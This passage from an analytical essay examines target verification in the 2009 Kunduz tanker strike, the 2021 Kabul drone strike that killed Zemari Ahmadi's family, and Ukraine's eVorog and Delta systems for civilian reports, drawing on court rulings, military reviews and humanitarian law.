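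The informant had also prompted the search that seemed to confirm his reliability. Buchholz and colleagues report that the intelligence officer wanted to look for the tankers partly to test him. The B-1 found them, but this confirmed only the location of two large vehicles, and a source who is accurate about locations can still be mistaken or lie about who people are. The prosecutor noted that the informant had also been reliable a few days earlier, though the judgment does not specify on what subject.

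This differs from the failure in the worked example on independence, where the ground observer repeats the remote sensor's mistake. At Kunduz, the camera gave no information about anyone's status, so the strike had two sources for the position of the tankers but only one for the absence of civilians. The agreement about position made it easy to overlook how little evidence there was that no civilians were present.

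Klein filled the gap with background knowledge. It was nearly two in the morning, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and insurgents often used the crossing. It was also Ramadan, when in his experience people stayed at home at night. Hanan's lawyers argued that many civilians were outside that night because it was Ramadan. The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal found that they had not offered suitable evidence for this. But an Afghan colleague at the base could probably have told Klein whether his assumption was reliable.

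The size of the crowd might have raised doubts too. The controller estimated about 70 people, which Klein considered realistic for four groups, since insurgents could call up reinforcements by phone. Elsewhere in his testimony he spoke of 30 to 50 fighters in the area. Hanan's lawyers said that Taliban groups usually had ten members or fewer, in which case four groups would account for at most 40 of the 70. The same court found no suitable evidence for this claim either. Buchholz and colleagues say the video showed people streaming in both directions between the tankers and the riverbank. Klein saw movement between the tankers and some pick-up trucks and concluded that insurgents were carrying off fuel for their own operations, though villagers filling cans would have looked similar.

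Accounts differ on whether anyone saw weapons. Klein testified that his controller had passed on a report from the B-1 crew of small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. Buchholz and colleagues say that the crew did not confirm this and that the video was not sharp enough to show it. The dispute matters less than it seems, because nobody denies that armed Taliban were there, and seeing a few rifles would not have shown that the people without rifles were fighters.

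The Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion, 2011) observed that Klein approved the strike more than an hour after refusing it, although the tactical picture had not changed. Klein would dispute that it had not changed, since the F-15s had shown him pick-ups on both sides of the river, which he took for a security cordon. But his only new information about whether civilians were present was more answers from the same man.

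### The low pass that Klein refused

The pilots had suggested a "show of force", a low, noisy pass to disperse the crowd. Klein remembered one such offer, at about 01:40, but Buchholz and colleagues count five. Klein refused because aircraft had been circling audibly for two hours and the people on the sandbank must have heard them. He and the controller had seen some people leave and come back, which they saw as a sign that the insurgents did not take the threat seriously. Villagers who had no reason to expect bombing might also have left and come back.

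In *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a teaching case for the ICRC, Rešlová asks whether a low pass by the aircraft could have served as additional verification. It probably wouldn't have separated fighters from villagers, since both would have run. Its main value would have been to give people a chance to get away before the bombs fell, which would have made the lack of verification less dangerous.

The prosecutor thought a warning unnecessary because one aim of the strike was to kill the Taliban fighters, and a warning could have defeated it. A warning would hardly have threatened the other aim, destroying the tankers and their fuel, because the tankers were stuck. If the danger to the base came from the tankers, Klein could have scattered the crowd and then bombed the tankers. Refusing the low pass made sense mainly if he also wanted to kill the people around them. He told the inquiry that the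 attack was meant to hit both the tankers and the insurgents immediately beside them. Targeting the fighters was lawful, but it made the strike depend on the informant being right about everyone else.

### How urgent the threat was

Klein had serious reasons to fear the tankers. A tanker bombing in Kandahar on 25 August had, by his account, killed 39 people. There had been intelligence warnings of vehicle bomb attacks on German bases, and insurgents had recently stolen another vehicle with German uniforms on board. Only a weak police post stood between the sandbank and his base, and he thought the tankers might come free at any minute. If they did, they would soon be among houses, where bombing them would endanger more people.

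He also had few ways to get a better look. Two of his companies were hours away in the north after one of the hardest days of fighting of his tour. Sending his remaining reserve to the river would probably have meant fighting through villages in the dark, with deaths among soldiers and civilians. The base's own reconnaissance equipment had run out of permitted operating hours, so using it would have required an exemption and left less reconnaissance for the next day's operations. The definition of "feasible" allows for such military considerations, and they make it hard to fault Klein for not sending a patrol.

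The case for acting at once is weaker. The tankers had been stuck for hours, and Buchholz and colleagues say the hijackers had been driving them away from the base. They also report that the informant had told the Germans the insurgents meant to empty the tankers, strip them and burn them on the sandbank. If so, the same informant Klein trusted about the people at the tankers had described a plan that posed no immediate danger to the base. Waiting carried a risk, because the F-15s might have been called to a battle elsewhere. But with an aircraft overhead, the Germans would have seen a tanker move and might have had a short time to strike before it reached the nearest houses.

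Klein had obtained those aircraft by stretching a rule. When the controller asked for a replacement for the B-1, headquarters said it could send one only for troops in contact. Klein declared troops in contact, although no German or Afghan soldiers were near the sandbank. He told the inquiry that the rules also allowed the declaration for an "imminent threat" and that commanders often used it to get a better view. He said he had never claimed his troops were under fire, but conceded that others might call his reading of the rule broad. Buchholz and colleagues call the declaration untrue. Klein did not ask a superior to approve the strike, and he let his legal adviser and most of his staff sleep. Nobody above him had set a deadline, so he alone decided not to wait.

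### How many people died

Nobody has established how many people the bombs killed. About ten minutes after the strike, the informant reported roughly 70 dead, including two Taliban leaders, and no civilians. The Germans' own report that night listed 56 dead and 14 who had fled, because the controller had assumed that the bombs killed 80% of the estimated 70 people. The two reports are hard to reconcile, since 70 deaths would have left no one to flee unless the original crowd was larger than 70. Klein nevertheless took the informant's message as confirmation.

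Later inquiries produced very different totals.

| Source | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan presidential commission, September 2009 | 99 | 30 |
| UN mission in Afghanistan | 109 on its list of victims | 74 |
| German federal prosecutor | Probably about 50 killed or injured | Significantly fewer than Taliban |
| Habibe Erfan, an Afghan local politician, from interviews in some of the villages | At least 113 | 113 |
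| German payments to families | 91 | Not specified |
| Range of reports found by the parliamentary inquiry | 14 to 142 | 14 to 113 |

The fireball burned many bodies beyond recognition, and local people removed the dead within hours. Klein did not send anyone to the site straight after the strike because, he said, he lacked the forces. A German team first reached the sandbank at 12:34 the next day, found no bodies and came under fire. The prosecutor ruled out exhumation and DNA tests because of local religious and social customs.

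The high figures may include errors in lists compiled from interviews, and relatives had reasons to describe the dead as civilians. The prosecutor's figure is hard to reconcile with Germany's payments to the families of 91 dead. Even the lowest civilian count in the table, 14, shows that the informant was wrong. He was right about some of the dead, since the prosecutor considered it certain that they included two known Taliban commanders.

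### The German prosecutor and courts

The federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation against Klein and his controller on 12 March 2010 and closed it on 16 April. To prove a war crime under German law, the prosecutor would have had to show that Klein was certain the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. Klein said he had expected none, and the prosecutor believed him. The others in the command post said they had expected none either, and neither the radio recordings nor the video contradicted these accounts.

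Ordinary murder law did not require certainty about civilian deaths, and the prosecutor thought the elements of murder were present. But a killing that humanitarian law permits is not a crime in Germany, so he had to decide whether the strike was lawful. He concluded that it was, because the circumstances and the informant's statements had given Klein no reason to suspect that civilians were present, further reconnaissance had not been possible in time, and the law did not require absolute certainty. He added that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. Breaches of NATO's rules of engagement were irrelevant, since those rules were stricter than the law.

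The finding on reconnaissance is open to question. It holds for sending a patrol or another aircraft, but the intelligence officer spoke to the informant by phone at least seven times and could plainly have asked where he was standing and how he recognised a fighter. The answers might have satisfied a reasonable commander, or shown that the informant was guessing. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible, and on this point Klein's side did less than it easily could have.

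Klein's other decisions count in his favour. He had refused the first proposal to strike, and earlier that evening he had decided against bombing the wrecked lorry because people lived nearby. He chose the smallest bombs available, though the pilots advised heavier ones, and had them fitted with delayed fuses to limit the blast. These decisions are hard to reconcile with not caring whom he killed. They fit better with a commander who took great care over the bombs' effects but was too easily satisfied that he knew who would be hit.

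In October 2011, the parliamentary inquiry found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the rules of engagement, and that the strike could not be considered proportionate and should not have gone ahead. But it also found his decision understandable, because he had acted to the best of his knowledge and to protect his soldiers.

Hanan tried to force a prosecution. The Düsseldorf Court of Appeal rejected his motion in February 2011 on formal grounds, because he had not dealt fully enough with the evidence in the case file. He had seen only the unclassified parts of that file. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear his complaint, reasoning that questioning more witnesses would not have changed the outcome, which depended on what Klein had known.

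He and another bereaved relative also sued Germany for compensation. They lost in Bonn and Cologne, and in October 2016 at the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The court ruled that individuals cannot claim damages directly under humanitarian law, and that German state liability law does not cover harm to foreigners in military operations abroad. It also upheld the finding that Klein could not objectively have foreseen the presence of civilians and had taken all feasible precautions. The court therefore did address the legality of the strike, and favoured Klein, although its other reasons were enough to decide the case.

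### What Strasbourg decided

Hanan took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights in 2016. He complained that Germany had breached its duty to investigate his sons' deaths effectively, which the court derives from the right to life. He did not ask the court to rule that the strike itself had violated that right. On 16 February 2021 the Grand Chamber held unanimously that the investigation had met the required standard. The judgment did not decide whether Klein had verified his target well enough, so it is much narrower than the court's later ruling on MH17.

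Germany argued that the court had no jurisdiction over a bombing in a combat zone that German troops did not control. The judges found that the case was linked closely enough to Germany for the duty to investigate to apply. Germany had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its soldiers in Afghanistan, so Afghan prosecutors could not act, and both international and German law required Germany to investigate a possible war crime. A state can therefore owe relatives a proper investigation of a strike abroad even if the court would not examine the killing itself.

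In the passages that Rešlová excerpts, the judges criticised parts of the German inquiry. They said that Klein should not have taken part in interviews and visits after the strike, and that it would have been better if soldiers from outside his command had joined the first inspection of the site. The judges decided that these faults had not undermined the result, because the finding about Klein's state of mind rested on radio recordings and infrared images that nobody could have altered. This evidence can show what Klein was told and what was on his screen, but it reveals little about what the informant could see. The prosecutor questioned four soldiers who had been in the command post, and neither the informant nor the interpreter was among them.

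ECCHR, the Berlin legal organisation that represented Hanan, objects that the prosecutor examined what Klein believed without testing the basis for his beliefs, and heard no survivor or eyewitness. It argues that Klein was at least grossly negligent in relying on aerial images and one informant. Verfassungsblog's *Tailoring the Jurisdiction of the ECHR* (2021) also calls the finding of no violation unconvincing, though it considers the ruling on jurisdiction important. ECCHR's objection is strongest on precautions, because the duty to verify concerns what the attacker did to avoid a mistake, even though an honest mistake can rule out a crime that requires intent.

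Germany paid 5,000 dollars in voluntary aid for each death it recognised, without admitting liability. According to ECCHR, Hanan received the money for only one of his two sons, and the families have had no official apology. The army promoted Klein to brigadier general in 2013.

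## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

On 29 August 2021, American forces used drones to track Zemari Ahmadi, an Afghan aid worker in Kabul, for eight hours before a missile killed him and nine other people at his home. They had nobody on the ground who could identify him. Before each of the Kunduz strikes, somebody on the ground had reported on the intended target, even if the report was wrong or concerned another building.

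### Sixty warnings and a white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State group, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians at Kabul airport. American troops had until 31 August to leave, and they were still flying people out of a city the Taliban now controlled.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, gave the fullest public timeline at a press briefing on 17 September (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, American officers received more than 60 reports of imminent threats. Most came from intercepted signals and some from human sources, and they did not all agree. Intelligence indicated that ISIS-K planners were using one compound in Kabul as a base, and reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla as part of the next attack.

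The car was a weak clue, since Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan, according to *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a Just Security article by a former government official. But as many as six Reaper drones were watching the compound that morning, and when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, the Americans began to follow it.

### Eight hours of errands

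The strike cell, the team that directed the surveillance and could order an attack, interpreted an ordinary working day as preparation for a bombing. The times come from McKenzie, and the innocent explanations come from Just Security and from Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021), who investigated the strike for the New York Times.

| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it | What was happening |
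|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men stop at the suspect compound and receive a bag | Suspicious, because the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi was picking up a colleague's computer on the way to work |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | Consistent with a new report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The compound was the office of Nutrition and Education International, the California-based aid group that employed Ahmadi |
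| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot of the car | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home, where the supply was erratic |
| 16:51 | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport | The closest it had come to the airport all day | Ahmadi had arrived home |

Between 16:11 and 16:39 the car dropped off three passengers at different places. A bomber might drop off accomplices before an attack, but someone giving colleagues a lift home would make the same kind of stops.

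Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force Inspector General, later reviewed the strike. He thought the intelligence had probably been sound and that the strike cell had matched it to the wrong house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. In September, McKenzie had said the compound was definitely linked to ISIS-K, saying militants had fired rockets from it the day after the strike. Later in the same briefing, he said only that the rockets came from near it. Just Security cites New York Times reporting that the military still did not know where the real ISIS-K house was. If Said is right, Ahmadi was initially linked to the plot only because he drove a very common car.

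### Two minutes over the courtyard

The missile hit at 16:53, about two minutes after Ahmadi backed into the courtyard. McKenzie said the strike cell fired then because the car had stopped, which seemed to reduce the danger to bystanders, and because it could have reached the airport boundary "in a matter of moments". The missile's fuse was set so that it would explode inside the car, also to reduce the danger to bystanders.

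The strike cell had studied the car for eight hours but had only about two minutes to assess the courtyard as a place to attack. A longer look would probably have revealed the family. If the car had held a bomb, waiting would also have given it time to leave, and a strike in the street might have killed more people. But American troops had already closed the airport gates, and the drones would have seen the car pull out, so the cell could probably have waited a few more minutes. Its commander had the authority to fire and chose when to do so.

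The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of Said's review, confirms that the strike killed three men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (2021) names the men as Ahmadi, his son Zamir (20) and his cousin Naser (30). The seven children included two more of Ahmadi's children, Faisal (16) and Farzad (10), as well as Malika (3) and Hayat (2).

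The strike cell reported only two people at the scene, both men. One was in the car, and the cell already suspected him. It took the other for a conspirator, apparently just because he walked up to the car. Just Security identifies him as Ahmadi's cousin, a former contractor for the American military.

The published summary says only that the assessment of who was in the target area was inaccurate. Said told reporters that the video showed evidence of a child at the compound two minutes before launch, but he called this "100 percent not obvious". According to Just Security, he later told the New York Times that by nine seconds before launch the footage showed two children and four adults. U.S. Central Command released about 25 minutes of footage in January 2022, and The Hill's *Declassified videos show US drone strike that killed 10 Afghan civilians* relays the New York Times's observation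 that the images are at times difficult to make out. That supports Said's view that a child was easy to miss, but it also means that not noticing children on the screen was poor evidence that there were none.

CIA staff warned that civilians were probably in the area, possibly including children in the car, Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*. The warning came just after the launch, seconds before the missile hit. Just Security adds that the CIA analysts were not in the same place as the strike cell and that their information did not reach it in time.

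### Why more footage did not help

Said attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as supporting it. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine's recommendation.

Most of what the drones showed fitted both explanations, like the outer wall and several buildings in the Kunduz description. Aid workers and bombers in Kabul might both drive Corollas, carry bags and load heavy containers, so watching more of the same behaviour would have done almost nothing to distinguish them.

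Extra hours of video can make analysts much more confident without making them any more accurate, as some invented figures show. Suppose the odds that a particular Corolla is carrying a bomb start at 1 to 20, and the drones then record six actions that a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to take. The odds should stay at 1 to 20. But if analysts treat each action as twice as likely from a bomber, they multiply the odds by 2⁶, or 64, which brings them to about 3 to 1, a probability of 76%. After ten such actions, they would be 98% sure.

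The report about an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies arrived at about the time that men were unloading the Corolla, and the coincidence deserved the strike cell's attention. But 60 reports came in over 36 hours, an average of one every 36 minutes, so some were likely to coincide with something that a busy driver did.

Just Security reports that the strike cell did not know one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of an American aid organisation. Knowing this could have helped the cell to choose between the two explanations. An aid office could in principle shelter a bomber, but it would also have been an ordinary explanation for the bags, the jugs and the passengers. Like the Kunduz gunship crew, which did not have its no-strike list, the strike cell lacked information that did not depend on the video.

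Officers reasoned the same way after the missile hit. They took the larger-than-expected fireball as proof that the car had held explosives. McKenzie later said the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car, though his analysts could not rule out a small amount of explosives. Within days, civilian experts consulted by the press saw clear signs, such as leaves still on nearby trees, that the missile had caused the only significant explosion.

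According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, military records released in January 2023 show that one witness heard about possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike, and that within three hours analysts believed three children had died. Yet on 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". Investigations by the New York Times and the Washington Post, summarised in Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021), later contradicted the Pentagon's account, and a week after that, on 17 September, the Pentagon admitted the mistake.

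### Whether a ground check was possible

Said told reporters that ground intelligence had not been available. McKenzie said that neither American troops nor any proxy force had been near the site to help with the strike. The withdrawal was not yet complete, so it does not explain their absence. American troops still held the airport several thousand metres away, but they could not safely leave it to stop a car in a city run by the Taliban, three days after a mass killing at the gate. The duty to take feasible precautions would hardly have required them to send a patrol.

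US forces could also have phoned someone nearby instead of sending a patrol. Ahmadi first reached his office at 9:35, more than seven hours before the strike. If they had identified the building, the aid group in California might have told them who drove its white Corolla, and its staff in Kabul could have told them what was in the jugs. The caller need not have revealed the reason for asking. The call might have gone unanswered, since it was a Sunday and still night in California. But there was time to try, and even learning the organisation's name would have helped.

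The Taliban, a second and much riskier possibility, could in principle have stopped the car and looked in the boot. They had set up an outer security perimeter around the airport, which McKenzie believed had prevented some attacks, though he said none of the intelligence for the strike came from them. But American commanders had little reason to trust them with a suspect's location, and a warning from the Americans could have been fatal for an innocent driver too.

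The Americans had some ground intelligence, because human sources had contributed to some of the 60 threat reports, but they lacked information about Ahmadi. An informant inside or close to an armed group may hear that it is planning a car bomb, but is unlikely to know an unrelated man who drives the same model of car. Soldiers who live in a district can ask a shopkeeper or a local colleague about him. A strike cell far from any troops has to find someone who knows him, reach that person quickly and decide whether to believe the answer, without causing the suspect to flee. Ground intelligence is therefore weakest when an army selects its target during the operation, as it did here.

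Distance also makes mistakes harder to discover. In the weeks after the strike, the Pentagon knew of no way to put its own investigators on the ground in Kabul. The newspapers had reporters and contacts there, and the New York Times used security-camera footage to reconstruct Ahmadi's movements almost minute by minute. Their work proves that people in the city had the missing information, but a strike cell might not have been able to collect it in an afternoon. The reporters had about twelve days and no fear that the car was about to explode.

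McKenzie cited a drone strike in Nangarhar province two days before the Kabul one as evidence that such attacks could succeed without troops nearby. That may be true, but John Kirby, the Pentagon press secretary, said at the same briefing that the Nangarhar strike would not be reviewed. The military had also called the Kabul strike a success until reporters investigated. The Intercept (2021) concluded that the evidence behind such strikes is "often razor thin". Neither one exposed mistake nor a list of successes that nobody has checked on the ground can show how often the evidence is that weak.

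The withdrawal may not have ruled out ground checks altogether. In July 2022, a drone killed al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, on the balcony of a house in Kabul. A senior intelligence official said that an American ground team had been in Afghanistan to support the strike, according to PBS NewsHour. But an administration official quoted in Government Executive's *Al Qaeda Leader Killed In US Drone Strike, Biden Says* (2022) said there were "zero" American personnel on the ground during the operation. Both statements could be true if the team left before the launch. Even if there was a team, it supported a strike on a known man at a known house, which is much easier than identifying a stranger in a moving car.

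### The review and its recommendations

Said's team spent 45 days on the review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. He found no violation of law. In his view, those involved had honestly believed they were stopping an imminent attack and had to decide within hours.

It is somewhat unclear how much time the Americans had. McKenzie said "this was not a rushed strike", then told reporters that "extreme time pressure" had prevented his forces from learning the target's usual pattern of life. The two remarks are compatible if eight hours was enough to follow one car carefully but not to learn who was driving it. The threat reports created the overall urgency, but none of them required the Americans to fire at 16:53. Rockets fired at the airport the next day suggest that at least some of the danger was real.

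Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing during operations, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike. The drone teams could give the strike cell extra context only through a secure chat. To counter confirmation bias, he proposed a "red team", someone in the strike cell whose job is to challenge its conclusions. Army Times (2021) quotes his example, in which that person points out that the activity on screen "could also be very benign".

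A challenger might have asked what an innocent driver's day would look like, or whose office the car was visiting. Asking would have taken very little effort. But a challenger who only watches the same video does not provide an independent check, and may come to share the team's assumptions after several hours. The challenger would have been most useful by sending somebody to find a new source.

Said limited his recommendations to urgent, defensive strikes in cities, because other counterterrorism strikes usually allow days of surveillance. Just Security objects that the failures in Kabul involved methods the military had refined over two decades. Outsiders cannot easily judge between them because the full review is classified, as is the DoD Office of Inspector General's separate *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan*, completed in August 2022.

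### Why nobody was punished

Said left decisions about discipline to commanders. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of U.S. Special Operations Command, for recommendations. On 13 December, Kirby said that neither had recommended punishing anyone and that Austin had accepted their proposals, according to a Pentagon transcript. Kirby blamed failures of process and execution, not negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

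Human Rights Watch (2021) criticised the decision as part of a repeated failure to respond properly when American strikes harm civilians. By contrast, after the Kunduz strike in 2015, the military disciplined members of the gunship's crew and several people above them, although their mistake was also unintentional. However, the Kunduz investigators had found breaches of the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, whereas Said found no violation of law in Kabul.

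There is a reasonable case against punishing analysts who followed their procedures and honestly misread a video. That case is a weaker defence of the commanders responsible for those procedures, under which no one had the job of questioning the team's assumptions. McKenzie declared himself "fully responsible" for the strike in September, and Austin later asked him and another general to consider consequences for it.

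### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

The rules for the Kabul strike required "reasonable certainty". McKenzie called the strike self-defence and said future attacks in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard. The higher standard usually applied to strikes outside conventional war zones was the White House's "near certainty". According to Kokotakis (2023), President Biden's memorandum of October 2022 required the president's permission and near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, everywhere except Iraq and Syria.

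A stricter standard would have helped in Kabul if it had required the strike cell to wait, watch the courtyard for longer or ask another source. If it had only required the cell to be more confident, it might have changed nothing. McKenzie found that the strike team had been "convinced" that the area was clear of civilians. In the invented example above, analysts who misread every observation eventually became 98% sure.

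The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms that President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules from his first term, known as the Principles, Standards, and Procedures. Those rules emphasise flexibility. They give agency heads the main responsibility for proposing and carrying out strikes, and the president can quickly give them more freedom on request, according to the ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill*. The ACLU criticises the programme and has represented Ahmadi's family. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also signed a directive easing limits on airstrikes. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the changes gave commanders more power to authorise strikes and widened the range of people they could target.

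The Pentagon also lost much of its work on the problem Said had identified in the courtyard. In 2022 it launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for closer analysis of risks before an attack and real-time mapping of where civilians were. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

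## Civilian reports checked by drones in Ukraine

The Americans who followed Zemari Ahmadi through Kabul had no quick way to ask anyone in the city about him. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine opened a channel for civilians to report what they saw to the army. When a civilian reports a target this way, drones or satellites provide the second check.

### What the login proves

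eVorog ("e-Enemy") is a Telegram chatbot for reporting Russian troops. The Economist describes it as apparently the first government-developed technology of its kind. The Ministry of Digital Transformation invited everyone to use it, according to LB.ua's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Telegram chatbot “eVoroh” (the enemy is here)* (2022). However, senders need an account with Diia, the government's app for identity documents and public services. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told Time that more than 17 million people, roughly 40% of the population, had one early in the war.

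After logging in, senders choose whether they saw equipment or soldiers, upload a photo or video, give the location and add a description (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches eVorog chatbot in Telegram*, 2022). McDonald points out in *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War* (2025) that a photo lets an army identify a vehicle without relying on the observer's knowledge of military equipment.

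Fedorov credits the Diia login with reducing fake reports from Russian sources, according to Rubryka's *‘YeVoroh’ chatbot proves effective as Ukrainians report hundreds of hostile activities weekly* (2025). That is plausible, since few people would lie to the army under their own names. But identifying the sender doesn't show whether they saw what they reported. Slava Churpita, a bar owner in Kyiv, told Business Insider that she had reported possible Russian drones because a neighbour who had seen them asked her to. She marked the information as second-hand. If she hadn't, and the neighbour had also sent a report, the army could have mistaken two reports of one sighting for independent confirmation.

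Reports have become much rarer. The ministry had counted 344,000 at one point in 2022 (Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports*) and 628,000 by September 2024 (UNN's *Ukrainians sent 628 thousand messages via eVorog chatbot*). In March 2025 Fedorov put the total at more than 660,000, with hundreds arriving each week (Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*). The last two totals imply about 1,200 a week, more than the hundreds Fedorov described, so officials may not always be counting the same thing. The totals don't show how many reports were accurate or led to a strike.

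A separate app, ePPO, collects reports of missiles and drones in flight. The user picks the type of threat, points the phone at it and presses a button. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the app had more than 850,000 users verified through Diia by 2026, and software combines their reports to estimate the object's direction and speed. Combining reports from many places reduces the effect of one mistaken observer.

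### From a report to a strike

Delta is the Ukrainian military's shared digital map of the battlefield. Volunteers began building it in the 2010s, and the Defence Ministry took it over in 2023. In July 2023, Ukraine's Operational Command North said that Delta took in residents' eVorog reports along with drone reconnaissance, satellite imagery and radio intercepts (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukrainian military shows its real-time intelligence sharing software*, 2023). An analyst can therefore compare a resident's report with images of the same place.

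Satellites cover all the occupied territory and help track changes there, while reconnaissance drones supply more detailed pictures of smaller areas. Ukrainian forces added more than 1,700 of these detailed pictures in July 2026, according to *See more, plan more precisely*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A picture from last week can confirm that a barn stands where a villager said it did, but only a current one can show whether a howitzer is still parked beside it.

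Each object on the map carries a classification, an image and details of its source, so that users can contact whoever reported it, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*. The gunship crew at Kunduz in 2015 had no such way to contact the Afghans who had described their target. In Ukraine, though, the source is normally another soldier. CSIS reports that, after almost three years of war, military personnel were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. Even at 1,200 a week, civilian reports would equal only about 1% of that number. They probably mattered most in the first weeks, when one of Delta's founders used them, along with other intelligence, to find weak points in the Russian columns approaching Kyiv.

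In the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, James Andreasen, an American helicopter instructor who spent six months with the US mission supporting Ukraine, describes how a target gets onto Delta's map. Software flags a probable vehicle in a drone's video. A person reviews it and classifies it only as specifically as the evidence allows, which may mean just "car" or "unknown". Other units add what they see. The commander responsible for the area can then attack without asking a distant headquarters to decide, within priorities and restrictions that superiors have set. Andreasen wants the US Army to buy Delta, so he has reason to present it favorably.

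Neither Andreasen nor CSIS mentions a rule requiring a drone check of the target before anyone fires on the basis of a civilian's report. The pilot of an attack drone normally sees the target through the drone's camera just before the strike, but gunners firing at a stored coordinate do not.

### What residents know, and how their reports mislead

A resident of an occupied town may know which school the soldiers sleep in and who still lives in the house they use as a headquarters. The strike cell in Kabul lacked this kind of knowledge.

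If a drone finds the lorry where the resident said it was, the analyst may also start to trust the resident's claims about people, as Colonel Klein did with his single informant in 2009. Ukraine has many possible informants, and a second resident who had not talked to the first would provide an independent check. In a small occupied village, though, there may be nobody else willing to answer.

Russia also has reasons to plant false reports, which could draw fire onto decoys or a house full of civilians. Fedorov said in 2025 that the Russians were trying to hamper eVorog. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said Russia manipulates the information in Delta, causing Ukraine's partners to see Russian advances that have not happened. He was referring to the front line, not civilian tips, but an enemy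 able to falsify one part of a shared map may be able to falsify others. A drone would expose a false report of tanks in an empty field, but probably not one of officers in a house with its curtains drawn.

Locations also go out of date. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026) quotes a battalion chief of staff who said that the first artillery rounds used to come at least 20 minutes after a unit's report, and now come after three to five. Ukraine's commanders have a good military reason for this speed, because targets used to vanish before the guns could fire.

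Faster guns do not help if the report is already late. Suppose, with invented figures, that vehicles stay in one place for two hours on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that a vehicle is still there *t* hours after someone saw it is then exp(−*t*/2), which is 96% after five minutes and 85% after 20 minutes. If a resident has to wait six hours before it is safe to take out a phone, the chance is only 5%. A fresh look by drone solves this problem for vehicles in the open, but not for a house that soldiers left yesterday and a family moved back into this morning.

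### When a report costs a civilian protection

The main objection to relying on people on the ground is that it endangers them. Part of the danger is legal, because reporting can count as taking a direct part in hostilities under Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine. The Israeli court had already treated collecting intelligence on the army as direct participation.

The ICRC has proposed three conditions, all of which an act must meet:

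- It is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from attack.
- It causes the harm directly, or forms an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- Its purpose is to help one side at the other's expense.

In the Lieber Institute's *Are Civilians Reporting With Cell Phones Directly Participating in Hostilities?* (2022), the lawyers Michael Schmitt and William Biggerstaff applied these conditions to ePPO and concluded that its users sometimes take a direct part in hostilities. In the app's first reported use in combat, Ukrainian forces targeted a missile seconds after receiving data from the app, so the causal link was very short. They argue that users lose protection while actively looking for Russian threats or reporting one, but not normally just for downloading the app.

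DeGroote (2025), in *Learning Lessons From Ukraine*, argues that civilians who provide information through such apps participate directly in hostilities only in exceptional circumstances, and presents Schmitt and Biggerstaff as holding the opposite view. The difference between "sometimes" and "exceptionally" may be smaller than it sounds, because much depends on what the sender reports. Sending a photo of a howitzer that gunners shell five minutes later seems to meet all three conditions. Sending a message that soldiers have moved into a school, which analysts combine with other intelligence over several weeks, probably does not meet the causation condition.

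Schmitt and Biggerstaff differ more sharply with the ICRC over how long the loss of protection lasts. The ICRC holds that civilians regain protection between acts. Schmitt and Biggerstaff consider this unworkable, and would allow attacks on someone who reports repeatedly until that person clearly stops. Anyone who stops without making it obvious risks being attacked by mistake. A villager who sends one report a week would lose protection for a few minutes each time on the ICRC's reading, but continuously on theirs. While protection is lost, an attacker also need not count the villager among the expected civilian casualties of a strike on something nearby.

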